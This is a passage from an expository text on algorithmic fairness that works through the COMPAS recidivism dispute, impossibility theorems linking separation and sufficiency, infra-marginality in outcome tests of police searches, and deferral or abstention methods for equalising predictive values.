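This is good evidence that the score from 1 to 10 comes close to sufficiency for general reoffending. The six-point gap in the low band is too large to be chance, but it may arise because the band covers four score values and Black defendants in it have more 3s and 4s. The evidence is weaker for violent reoffending. Among defendants rated low risk, 13% of Black defendants and 9% of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 47% and 38% among those rated high. Race multiplied the odds by 1.24 in that regression. This estimate was not statistically significant, but an effect of that size could well be real.

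Their other objections were weaker. They pointed out that Northpointe had developed the recidivism score for people on probation and parole, while ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial, but their own reanalysis used the same defendants. They also objected to grouping medium with high scores, and recalculated the error rates counting only high scores as higher-risk. The false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose from about two to nearly three. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs.

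Flores and colleagues also objected to a regression in which ProPublica predicted a defendant's score from race, age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants who were alike on the other variables. Flores and colleagues thought the prediction should run the other way, because the score comes before any reoffending. But separation also compares people with the same outcome, so the regression is a reasonable way to test it. Psychologists had faced the same choice between predicting test scores from grades and predicting grades from test scores.

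*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) interprets the whole dispute as a conflict between separation and sufficiency. The published figures support this interpretation, since ProPublica reported the rates relevant to both criteria and neither side had to dispute the other's arithmetic.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica made a mistake in building its two-year file and kept too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, and the removed reoffenders had about the same mix of risk labels as the rest. But if the correction removes the same proportion of reoffenders from every cell of the table, the positive predictive values fall to about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants.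 These remain similar, but a higher-risk label predicts reoffending much less reliably than it did in the uncorrected data.

COMPAS violated sufficiency by sex. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same label. A judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

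### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates followed from the predictive parity Northpointe was defending. Take a group of N people with base rate b. The number of reoffenders with a higher-risk label is b × (1 − FNR) × N, and the number of non-reoffenders with one is (1 − b) × FPR × N. PPV is the share of labelled people who reoffend, so the second number divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging gives

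FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With ProPublica's counts, the right-hand side is

- 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants
- 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants

The first factor, b / (1 − b), is the base rate expressed as odds. Northpointe could not change it by redesigning the score. If the PPV and the FNR are both equal across groups, the ratio of the false positive rates must equal the ratio of these odds, which here is 1.63. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, for example, the false positive rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so different base rates account for much but not all of the disparity ProPublica reported. The rest comes from the lower FNR for Black defendants, partly offset by their higher PPV.

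A designer can shift the inequality from one error rate to the other. If the PPV stays at 0.6 and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, the identity requires false negative rates of 58% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants. Defendants who do not reoffend then face the same risk of a wrong label whatever their race, but Black defendants who reoffend are much more likely than white defendants who reoffend to be labeled low risk.

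These differences matter when a high-risk label brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than low-risk defendants. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap in average sentence between two racial groups equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. If the sentences were one year and three years, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would serve about five months more on average than white non-reoffenders. When a high-risk label brings help, such as closer support after release, the same gap benefits the group with more false positives.

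The identity has an exception when PPV is 1. Everyone labelled would then reoffend, so FPR is 0 in both groups whatever the base rates. A tool that labels half the reoffenders in each group and nobody else satisfies both predictive parity and separation. It still violates full sufficiency, because at the Broward base rates 35% of unlabelled Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 25% of unlabelled white defendants.

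### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved one for scores that estimate a probability. They considered any method that sorts people into bins, with or without a lottery, and gives each bin a score between 0 and 1. They asked for three conditions:

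- (A) Calibration within groups: the score is group-calibrated.
- (B) Balance for the negative class: people with Y = 0 have the same average score in both groups.
- (C) Balance for the positive class: people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups.

Conditions B and C are weaker than separation because they require only the average scores to match, not the whole distribution. Under the theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that everyone's chance of Y = 1, given what the decision maker knows about them, is 0 or 1.

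The proof starts from the fact that calibrated scores average out to the base rate. Let x be the average score of people with Y = 0 and y the average score of people with Y = 1. Then in each group

(1 − b) × x + b × y = b, or equivalently x = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − y)

Conditions B and C require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If the base rates differ, the odds b / (1 − b) differ, and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − y = 0. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with Y = 1 has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

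The theorem holds for any method of computing the score, including methods that use group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the decision maker knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of features. Better data would therefore not remove the conflict unless they made the outcome predictable.

When base rates are equal, the three conditions can be satisfied together, but doing so may require discarding useful information. Giving everyone the base rate as a score always works, but that score is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. Suppose half of each group would reoffend. In group A, the available data separate people with a 90% chance of reoffending from those with a 10% chance. In group B, the data don't separate people at all, so everyone gets a score of 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the average score among reoffenders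 is 0.82 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The only way to satisfy all three conditions is to give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 too, ignoring everything known about them. In less extreme cases, more informative scores may satisfy all three conditions, but finding them can be hard. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, if everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether such scores exist is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

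### A proof from Bayes' rule

A short argument covers labels and scores together, and does not need the score to be a probability. For any group a and any score value s, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) / P(Y = 0 | S = s, A = a) = [P(Y = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = 0 | A = a)] × [P(S = s | Y = 1, A = a) / P(S = s | Y = 0, A = a)]

The odds of reoffending at score s equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of the score's frequency among reoffenders to its frequency among non-reoffenders. Sufficiency makes the odds at each score the same in both groups, and separation does the same for the ratio. If every score value occurs with both outcomes, neither quantity is zero or infinite, so dividing the odds by the ratio shows that the base-rate odds must also be equal.

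The argument requires only one score value that occurs with both outcomes. When base rates are unequal, a score can therefore avoid the incompatibility only if it has no such value, which means it predicts perfectly.

Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that sufficiency and separation can sometimes hold together in nontrivial cases when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a bank can identify every future defaulter but cannot tell who will repay on time and who will repay late. If 80% of those who repay do so on time in both groups, a score that only flags defaulters satisfies both criteria, even though it predicts imperfectly and one group may default more often. This works because on-time and late repayment, which the bank cannot tell apart, occur in the same ratio in both groups, and it is hard to see why that would often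 be true.

The proof gives no reason to keep one criterion over the other, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend a choice. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) proves the conflict from the same independence conditions, but concludes that separation is fundamentally unhelpful and that the choice is not just a matter of taste. That conclusion needs a further argument about what a decision maker owes people whose outcomes are still unknown. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* objects to both of the usual responses, choosing one criterion or balancing several, because each accepts the conflict as a limit on reform. It argues for finding ways to avoid the conflict when using algorithms.

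### Adding independence, and longer checklists

Independence is also hard to combine with separation or sufficiency. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, when base rates differ, a score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. The second result holds because a score that satisfies sufficiency can be relabelled to be calibrated within each group. Its average in each group then equals that group's base rate, but independence would require the averages to be equal across groups.

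Their main theorem, which gives the paper its name, concerns finite checklists of fairness criteria. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for a selected person and 0 for anyone else. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds when the difference is perpendicular to its direction. In an infinite-dimensional space, a nonzero vector can be perpendicular to any finite number of directions, but it is never perpendicular to itself. So whenever the groups' data differ, the groups violate some criterion that is not on the checklist, even if their base rates are equal.

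The theorem shows that passing a list of tests cannot establish that two groups are alike in every respect. It less clearly shows unfairness, because the violated criterion might compare average age or some combination of features that nobody has reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola themselves conclude that one should choose criteria for the people a model affects, and some violations will matter much more than others.

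### How large the conflict has to be

The exact theorems only rule out meeting both criteria perfectly, which would not happen in any real dataset anyway. A court might accept small violations of both, but whether the violations can be kept small depends on the gap in base rates and on how well the score predicts.

The equation behind Kleinberg and colleagues' proof implies that if a calibrated score gives reoffenders the same average y in both groups, the averages for non-reoffenders differ by (1 − y) times the gap in base-rate odds. That gap is 0.41 in Broward County, so when reoffenders average 0.6, the non-reoffenders' averages differ by 16 percentage points. Reducing the difference to 5 points would require reoffenders to average about 0.88, which would take far better prediction than COMPAS offers. But if the base rates were 40% and 39%, the difference would be less than 2 points when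 reoffenders average 0.6.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or people with Y = 1 average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. Base rates in Broward County differ by 0.12, so reoffenders would need an average score of almost 0.9. With an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer restricts the Broward scores. The theorem proves that the conflict remains when one allows a tiny error, but for errors a court might accept, the direct calculation is more informative.

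Matsui Smola and Smola approach the same problem by counting criteria for separation. If a calibrated score satisfies the best m of these criteria, its average error, measured as the distance between score and outcome, is at most 1 / (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates). This bound is also loose when m is small. With the Broward gap, it falls to 0.1 only when m is nearly 7,000.

### Measuring the deviation

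Studying compromises between separation and sufficiency requires a measure of how far a rule is from each criterion. Benger and Ligett (2025) propose a family of such measures. Each criterion requires two variables to be independent given a third, so they measure how strongly the two are still associated given the third. The deviation from separation is the remaining association between group and decision given the outcome, and the deviation from sufficiency is the remaining association between group and outcome given the decision. With the measures they mainly consider, a deviation is zero exactly when the criterion holds.

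In the simplest version, for yes-or-no decisions, the deviation from separation is the average over all people of

| P(D = 1 | A, Y) − P(D = 1 | Y) |

The deviation from separation is the average distance between the selection rate among people who share a person's group and outcome and the rate among everyone with that outcome. Swapping decision and outcome gives the deviation from sufficiency. For ProPublica's counts, the deviations are 0.098 from separation and 0.023 from sufficiency. By this measure, COMPAS was about four times as far from separation, the criterion ProPublica used, as from sufficiency, the criterion Northpointe's side defended. Because the measure is an average, a severe violation against a small group barely raises it, a drawback that Benger and Ligett acknowledge.

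They prove that, when the available features reveal group membership, the best attainable combinations of deviation from sufficiency and deviation from separation form a convex curve. Starting from exact sufficiency, the first small deviation from it reduces the deviation from separation the most, and further increases of the same size reduce it less. If the features do not fully reveal the group, exact sufficiency may be unattainable.

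The curve alone is a poor guide to policy, because a tool that gives everyone the same score satisfies separation but is useless. Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, therefore train models to balance sufficiency and separation while keeping accuracy at a similar level, and report better compromises than existing methods achieve. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, considers only separation and studies how much predictive information is lost as the deviation from it shrinks. If the decision maker may choose between predictors at random, each further reduction in the deviation loses at least as much information as the one before, so the last steps towards exact separation lose the most.

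*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a tool can stay calibrated and satisfy half of separation by equalizing one error rate, such as the false negative rate, but only if it discards information about some people at random. Suppose the average score of reoffenders is 0.82 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.66 in the other group. Replacing the scores of a random half of the first group with 0.5 keeps the scores calibrated and lowers its reoffenders' average to 0.66. But a defendant with a 10% chance of reoffending may then be randomly assigned a score of 0.5.

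The two criteria can also be applied to different things. The proofs concern a single score or a single decision that satisfies both, so a court could still use a calibrated score and make decisions with equal error rates, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group, although those decisions would violate sufficiency.

If the decisions must satisfy sufficiency exactly, the deviation from separation still varies from rule to rule. Let μ be the overall selection rate, π the overall base rate and p the common PPV. In their 2026 paper, Benger and Ligett derive

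deviation from separation = K × [(1 − μ) / (p − π) − μ(p − π) / (π(1 − π))]

where K is twice the product of the two groups' population shares, multiplied by the gap in base rates. For the bank that lends to 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, μ is 0.35, π is 0.41, p is 0.8 and K is 0.09, so the deviation is 0.099. If the bank could raise the PPV to 0.9 in both groups while making the same total number of loans and keeping the FORs equal, the deviation would fall to 0.056.

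## Why thresholding a calibrated score breaks sufficiency, 2017 to 2021

A bank or court with a group-calibrated score has to turn it into yes-or-no decisions. Applying one cutoff to everybody serves the decision maker at least as well as any other rule based on the score, but the resulting decisions usually violate sufficiency even though the score satisfies it. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers worked out why, disagreed about whether it matters, and showed that a decision maker can equalize predictive values across groups by leaving some cases undecided.

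### The best rule without a fairness constraint

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied pretrial detention. Here Y = 1 means that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and D = 1 means that the court detains the defendant. They measured how well a decision rule serves the public by

utility = P(D = 1 and Y = 1) − c × P(D = 1)

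The first term counts the violent crimes that detention prevents. The second subtracts a penalty c, between 0 and 1, for each person detained, where preventing one crime is worth 1.

Maximising this utility also minimises the cost of errors if c is the cost threshold from Petersen's approach, F / (F + R), where F is the cost of selecting someone with Y = 0 and R the cost of rejecting someone with Y = 1. In that case

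average cost of errors = R × base rate − (F + R) × utility

and the decision maker can't change the first term. When the two errors cost the same, the best rule is therefore also the most accurate one.

Selecting someone whose chance of Y = 1 is p adds p − c to the expected utility, and not selecting them adds nothing. The best rule therefore selects everyone with p above c and nobody with p below it. Group membership matters only if it changes the estimate of p. A court that can detain only a fixed number of people should also use a single cutoff, set so that the number of people above it matches the number it can detain.

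Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rules under independence, or under equal false positive rates, also use cutoffs, but the cutoffs generally differ by group. Using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, and assuming that the court detains 30% of them, they estimated how these constraints would affect violent crime. A single cutoff would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Compared with a single cutoff, requiring equal detention rates would raise violent crime among released defendants by an estimated 9%, and requiring equal false positive rates would raise it by an estimated 7%. They did not estimate the effect of requiring equal positive predictive values (PPV).

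### Two groups and four scores

Suppose a bank's group-calibrated score takes only four values, and 100 people apply from each of two groups.

| Score | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 |
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The bank considers the two errors equally costly, so it lends to everyone with a score above 0.5.

| | Low group | High group |
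|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 30 | 80 |
| Borrowers who repay | 20 | 58 |
| PPV | 0.667 | 0.725 |
| Refused applicants | 70 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 20 | 6 |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Overall accuracy is 0.71, and no other rule based on these scores does better. But PPV and FOR both differ across groups. Approved applicants from the high group repay more often, so an applicant's group helps predict repayment for someone who knows only that the bank approved the loan, though not for someone who knows the applicant's score.

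### Why the cut breaks it

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, prove that if a score is calibrated within each group and decisions depend only on score and group, each group's PPV equals the average score of its selected members, and its FOR equals the average score of its rejected members. In the example, the low group's borrowers are 10 people with a score of 0.8 and 20 with 0.6, so the group's PPV is 0.667. The high group's borrowers are 50 people with 0.8 and 30 with 0.6, so its PPV is 0.725. The PPVs differ even though the cutoff is the same, because a larger share of the high group's borrowers have a score of 0.8.

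A cutoff fixes the lowest score that the bank accepts, but the average scores of accepted and rejected applicants still depend on how each group's scores are distributed on either side of it. Here the high group's 20 rejected applicants are split evenly between scores of 0.4 and 0.2, while most of the low group's rejected applicants score 0.2.

Some cutoffs equalise only one of the two rates. If the bank lends only to people with a score of 0.8, the PPV is 0.8 in both groups, because every borrower has the same score, but the FOR is 0.36 in the low group and 0.48 in the high group. If the bank refuses only people with a score of 0.2, the FOR is 0.2 in both groups, but the PPV is 0.53 in the low group and 0.69 in the high group. Canetti and colleagues show that for some calibrated scores, a single cutoff equalises PPV only if the bank selects only people with the top score. A continuous score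 may have no top score, and then no single cutoff equalises PPV.

If a score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision made by applying a cutoff to it, as Benger and Ligett point out. Independence means that the score has the same distribution in both groups, so anything the bank computes from the score alone, including a yes-or-no decision, has the same distribution in both groups too. The same argument works for separation when applied separately to the people with Y = 1 and the people with Y = 0.

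Sufficiency compares outcomes among people with the same score, but a cutoff pools people with different scores. Knowing that an applicant was approved gives less information than knowing whether the score was 0.8 or 0.6. The applicant's group then supplies some of the missing information, because approved applicants from the higher-scoring group more often have the higher score. This loss of information would be harmless if both groups had the same distribution of scores, but that requires equal base rates, because calibrated scores in each group average to that group's base rate.

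### Infra-marginality

Economists knew this problem from research on discrimination. An auditor who finds that a bank approves fewer minority applicants can't tell whether the bank is biased or the applicants differ in ways missing from the data. Gary Becker therefore proposed comparing the success rates of decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably held them to a higher standard. This outcome test treats unequal PPV as evidence of a double standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular empirical methods for detecting discrimination.

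The outcome test gives the wrong answer in the four-score example. The bank uses one cutoff for everyone, but the high group's borrowers repay more often, so an auditor would conclude that the bank holds that group to a stricter standard. The standard is determined by the repayment probability of the last person selected, at the margin, whereas PPV averages over everyone selected. The problem is called infra-marginality because that average includes people inside the margin. Petersen and Novick had drawn the same distinction in 1976 when they separated equal risk at the cutoff from equal PPV.

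*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches to illustrate how a single threshold can produce different success rates across groups. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell the types apart. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, 75% of searches of white drivers succeed but only 50% of searches of Black drivers do. The outcome test would indicate bias against Black drivers even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

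Adding search rates doesn't solve the problem, because different thresholds can produce the same search rates and hit rates. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first, officers search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers who have at least a 35% chance, so they are harder on red drivers. In the second, the threshold for red drivers is still 30% but the threshold for blue drivers is 25%, so officers are harder on blue drivers.

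To find out whether this happens in practice, they analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. Their threshold test assumes that an officer estimates each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches when it exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the department. The test then estimates the thresholds and distributions of chances that best explain the observed searches and contraband finds. The last column gives the 95% credible interval, which contains the threshold with 95% probability under the model.

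| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Searches of Black drivers succeeded almost as often as searches of white drivers, yet the estimated threshold for Black drivers was less than half as high. The estimated threshold for Asian drivers was close to that for white drivers, although the lower success rate of searches of them wrongly suggests discrimination.

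In Raleigh, the outcome test appears to get the direction of bias wrong. Officers found contraband on 16% of searched Black drivers and 13% of searched white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. The estimated thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. A likely explanation is that officers more often saw suspected contraband before searching Black drivers. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to such a search, and these searches succeed about half the time. They raise the average success rate but provide little evidence of how readily officers search when the grounds for suspicion are weak.

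These threshold estimates depend on the model. Each race in each department has three unknowns (the threshold and two numbers describing the distribution of chances) but only two observed rates. To estimate the unknowns, Simoiu and colleagues assume that the distributions combine an effect of race with an effect of department, and that thresholds vary around a typical value for each race. Their main result held when they split the data by year, time of day, age or sex, and when they kept only searches for which officers recorded probable cause. But the data don't record which offence an officer suspected. If officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana, and more often suspect Black drivers of carrying cocaine, the lower threshold might have a cause other than bias. The analysis provides strong evidence that success rates can mislead, but its estimate of the size of the double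 standard is less certain.

### Does unequal PPV matter?

If one cutoff applies to everyone, it is hard to call the resulting gap in PPV unequal treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a single cutoff satisfies an important idea of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard. An auditor who can read an algorithm's cutoff directly doesn't need infra-marginal statistics, which were a way to infer a hidden standard from its results. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, makes a similar point about hiring. The average performance of people hired from each group depends on how qualifications are distributed, so it doesn't show whether the employer used different standards.

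Equalising PPV with cutoffs would also require a double standard, and usually one that hurts the worse-off group. To raise the low group's PPV to 0.725, for example, the bank would have to refuse 70% of that group's applicants with a score of 0.6 while accepting every high-group applicant with the same score. Canetti and colleagues, who were looking for ways to equalise PPV, thought such a result blatantly unfair. In criminal justice the worse-off group starts with the higher PPV, but equalising would still hurt it. Black defendants in Broward County have more high scores, so a single cutoff gives them a higher PPV, and equalising it means labelling them high-risk at lower scores than white defendants.

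The case for a single cutoff assumes that each score is the best available estimate of a person's chance of reoffending, and the best reply is that calibration doesn't guarantee this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of an official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20% of each group would reoffend, and he detains anyone who scores above 30%. For Black defendants, he uses prior arrests and other information to assign scores of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, he ignores this information and gives everyone a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the cutoff is the same, but he detains only Black defendants.

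The bank could discriminate in the same way. If it gave everyone in the low group a score of 0.40, the scores would still be calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude the entire group, including the 30 people the bank would have approved with better scores. Redlining, in which lenders refused applicants because of where they lived, also relied on a crude category. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes that an analysis that adjusts for neighbourhood would find no discrimination in redlining, because the neighbourhood was the means of discriminating.

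This reply shows that calibration and a single cutoff are not enough for fair treatment, but it does not make unequal PPV good evidence of unfairness. When the bank lends to nobody in the low group, that group has no PPV to compare. The FOR would be 0.40 in the low group and 0.30 in the high group, which might alert an auditor, but scores designed in good faith can also produce a gap in FOR. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that scores and outcomes alone can't establish whether someone designed the scores to discriminate. An auditor also needs to know what information the designer had and left out.

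Equal predictive values also matter when no one is applying a double standard. People who see only the decision will misjudge someone if the same decision means different things in different groups, as the COMPAS label "high risk" did for men and women. Showing them a group-calibrated score would solve this without changing the cutoff. If they can't see the score, the decision itself has to satisfy sufficiency.

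### Leaving some cases undecided

Setting a separate cutoff for each group can equalise PPV under mild conditions. Canetti and colleagues prove that if the same score values occur in every group, and there are at least two of them, the decision maker can set each group's PPV to any value between the highest base rate and the top score. This may require a lottery at the cutoff. Some such condition is needed because if everyone in a group has a score equal to its base rate, the group's PPV is the base rate whatever the decision maker does.

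Equalising PPV and FOR together is harder because a group's single cutoff determines both. Suppose two groups have a base rate of 0.5, but scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and concentrated around 0.5 in the other. By the base-rate identity, equal PPV and equal FOR would require equal selection rates. But if a lender accepts the same share of each group, such as the top 30%, the accepted applicants from the group with more spread-out scores have a higher average score, and therefore a higher PPV. No pair of cutoffs can equalise both rates in this example.

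Canetti and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the decision maker defer, that is, pass a case to someone else for a slower or more careful decision. Each group has two cutoffs. The decision maker selects people above the upper cutoff, rejects people below the lower one and defers the rest. PPV then depends only on the upper cutoff and FOR only on the lower one, so the decision maker can adjust the two rates separately. If a group's cutoffs cross, the decision maker moves them until they meet, which raises that group's PPV or lowers its FOR. The decision maker then tightens the other groups' cutoffs to match.

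With the four scores, the bank can defer 70% of the low group's applicants who score 0.6 and 25% of the high group's applicants who score 0.4, and decide on the rest as before. Both groups then have a PPV of 0.725 and an FOR of 0.286. The bank defers 14% of the low group but 2.5% of the high group.

A second method also equalises the false positive and false negative rates among the people who get a decision. The decision maker defers people at random, with probabilities that depend on score and group, until the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in every group. A single cutoff then gives every group the same error rates and predictive values. This doesn't contradict the proofs of 2016 and 2017, because the deferrals also equalise the base rates among those who remain.

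Equalizing PPV and FOR this way can leave many applicants without a decision. In the example, the bank could decide on equal numbers from each group at each score, limited by the smaller group's count: 10, 20, 10 and 10 people at the four scores. PPV would be 0.667 and FOR 0.3 in both groups, but the bank would make no decision on half of all applicants. These include 40 of the 50 high-group applicants with a score of 0.8, about whom the bank has little doubt.

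Canetti and colleagues tried both methods on COMPAS scores for 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Two cutoffs per group made PPV and FOR roughly equal across groups while deferring fewer than 20% of defendants, but the resulting rule was much stricter for Black defendants. Matching the score distributions required deferring about 25% of all defendants if deferrals fell only on white defendants or equally on both groups, and about 36% if they fell only on Black defendants. Most of the deferred defendants had very high or very low scores, where the tool's predictions were relatively certain.

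Whether deferral helps depends on what happens to the deferred cases. A defendant may stay in jail until another hearing, and a delayed loan may hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one. Further medical tests may settle a diagnosis, but a judge who takes over a bail decision can be wrong or biased. Once someone has decided the deferred cases, the incompatibility proofs apply to all the decisions together, so equal rates among the cases decided first don't make the whole process satisfy every criterion.

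Error rates also depend on how deferrals are counted. Canetti and colleagues calculate error rates only among people whom the tool does not defer. Suppose a tool labels half of a group's non-reoffenders high-risk. Its false positive rate is 50% if it labels the rest low-risk, but 100% if it defers them all. Counting deferrals as correct would give 50% in both cases, which is reasonable only if the later decision is very accurate.

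### Abstaining when confidence is low

Most systems that abstain do so simply because they are unsure. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces this practice, known as selective classification, to work by Chow in 1970. A system predicts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and its coverage is the share of cases where it predicts. Accuracy usually rises as coverage falls, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups even while average accuracy improves. This can happen when a model's most confident predictions for one group are often wrong, because abstaining removes the better predictions for that group and keeps the worse ones.

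Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* that if a score is calibrated within each group, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy or precision (PPV) in any group. The result applies when a system predicts the more likely outcome and uses that outcome's estimated probability as its confidence. Calibration means that predictions made with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time in every group. Dropping the least confident predictions removes those most likely to be wrong, so the share of correct predictions among the rest can't fall.

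With the four scores, the bank is 80% confident about applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and 60% confident about the others. If it decides only the 80% cases, PPV rises from 0.667 in the low group and 0.725 in the high group to 0.8 in both. Under the theorem, every group improves, but one could improve much faster than another, so equal PPVs aren't guaranteed. Lee and colleagues expect gaps to shrink in most applications because precision in the best-performing group soon approaches 1 and has little room left to rise.

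They also devised a training method that pushes a model towards sufficiency. The model converts its data into features, such as a numerical summary of a photograph, and the method fits a separate predictor to these features for each group. If the features satisfy sufficiency, a predictor fitted to one group should work equally well for another. The method therefore penalises features for which the predictor for a person's own group does better than the predictor for a randomly drawn group.

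Lee and colleagues tested this on four datasets. The models predicted income from census data (Adult), blond hair from celebrity photographs (CelebA), toxicity from online comments (Civil Comments) and a lung condition from chest X-rays (CheXpert). The groups were the two sexes in Adult and CelebA, comments that did or didn't mention Christianity, and patients with or without a support device such as a chest tube. The baselines were ordinary training and a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. The figures below are averages over all levels of coverage.

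| Dataset | Precision gap, ordinary training | Precision gap, worst-group training | Precision gap, sufficiency training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, sufficiency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.931 | 0.887 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.852 | 0.975 |
| Civil Comments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.943 |
| CheXpert | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

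Sufficiency training produced the smallest gap on every dataset. The largest improvement, on Adult, is partly artificial, because Lee and colleagues had deleted all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a bias for the method to correct. The method also lowered accuracy on Adult by more than four percentage points. On CheXpert, where they made no such change, it halved the gap and slightly raised accuracy.

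*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the theorem to predictions of quantities such as costs or grades. If the features satisfy sufficiency and the system abstains where outcomes vary most, its average squared error falls in every group as it makes fewer predictions.

None of these guarantees covers who goes without a decision. In the four-score example, deciding only the confident cases leaves 50% of the low group and 40% of the high group without one. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* warns that confidence-based abstention disproportionately affects small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when the data rule out every fair deterministic prediction for a subgroup, so that no subgroup loses decisions merely because it is small.

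## How scores come to satisfy sufficiency, and whether that makes them fair, 2018 to 2025

A lender that trains a model only to predict repayment often gets a score that roughly satisfies sufficiency. Researchers have worked out when this happens and how to repair a score when it doesn't. But if ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency, satisfying it may be weak evidence of fairness. Philosophers also disagree about whether fairness requires sufficiency.

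### Sufficiency as a by-product of accuracy

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied the usual way of building a score. An analyst picks a family of models, such as logistic regressions, and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on past cases. With squared loss, each prediction costs (score − Y)². Liu and colleagues compared the resulting score with a benchmark, the best predictor that may use the protected attribute A as well as the other features X:

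benchmark = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

A score's excess loss is its expected loss minus the benchmark's. The sufficiency gap measures how far the score is from satisfying the criterion:

sufficiency gap = average over all people of | P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, A) |

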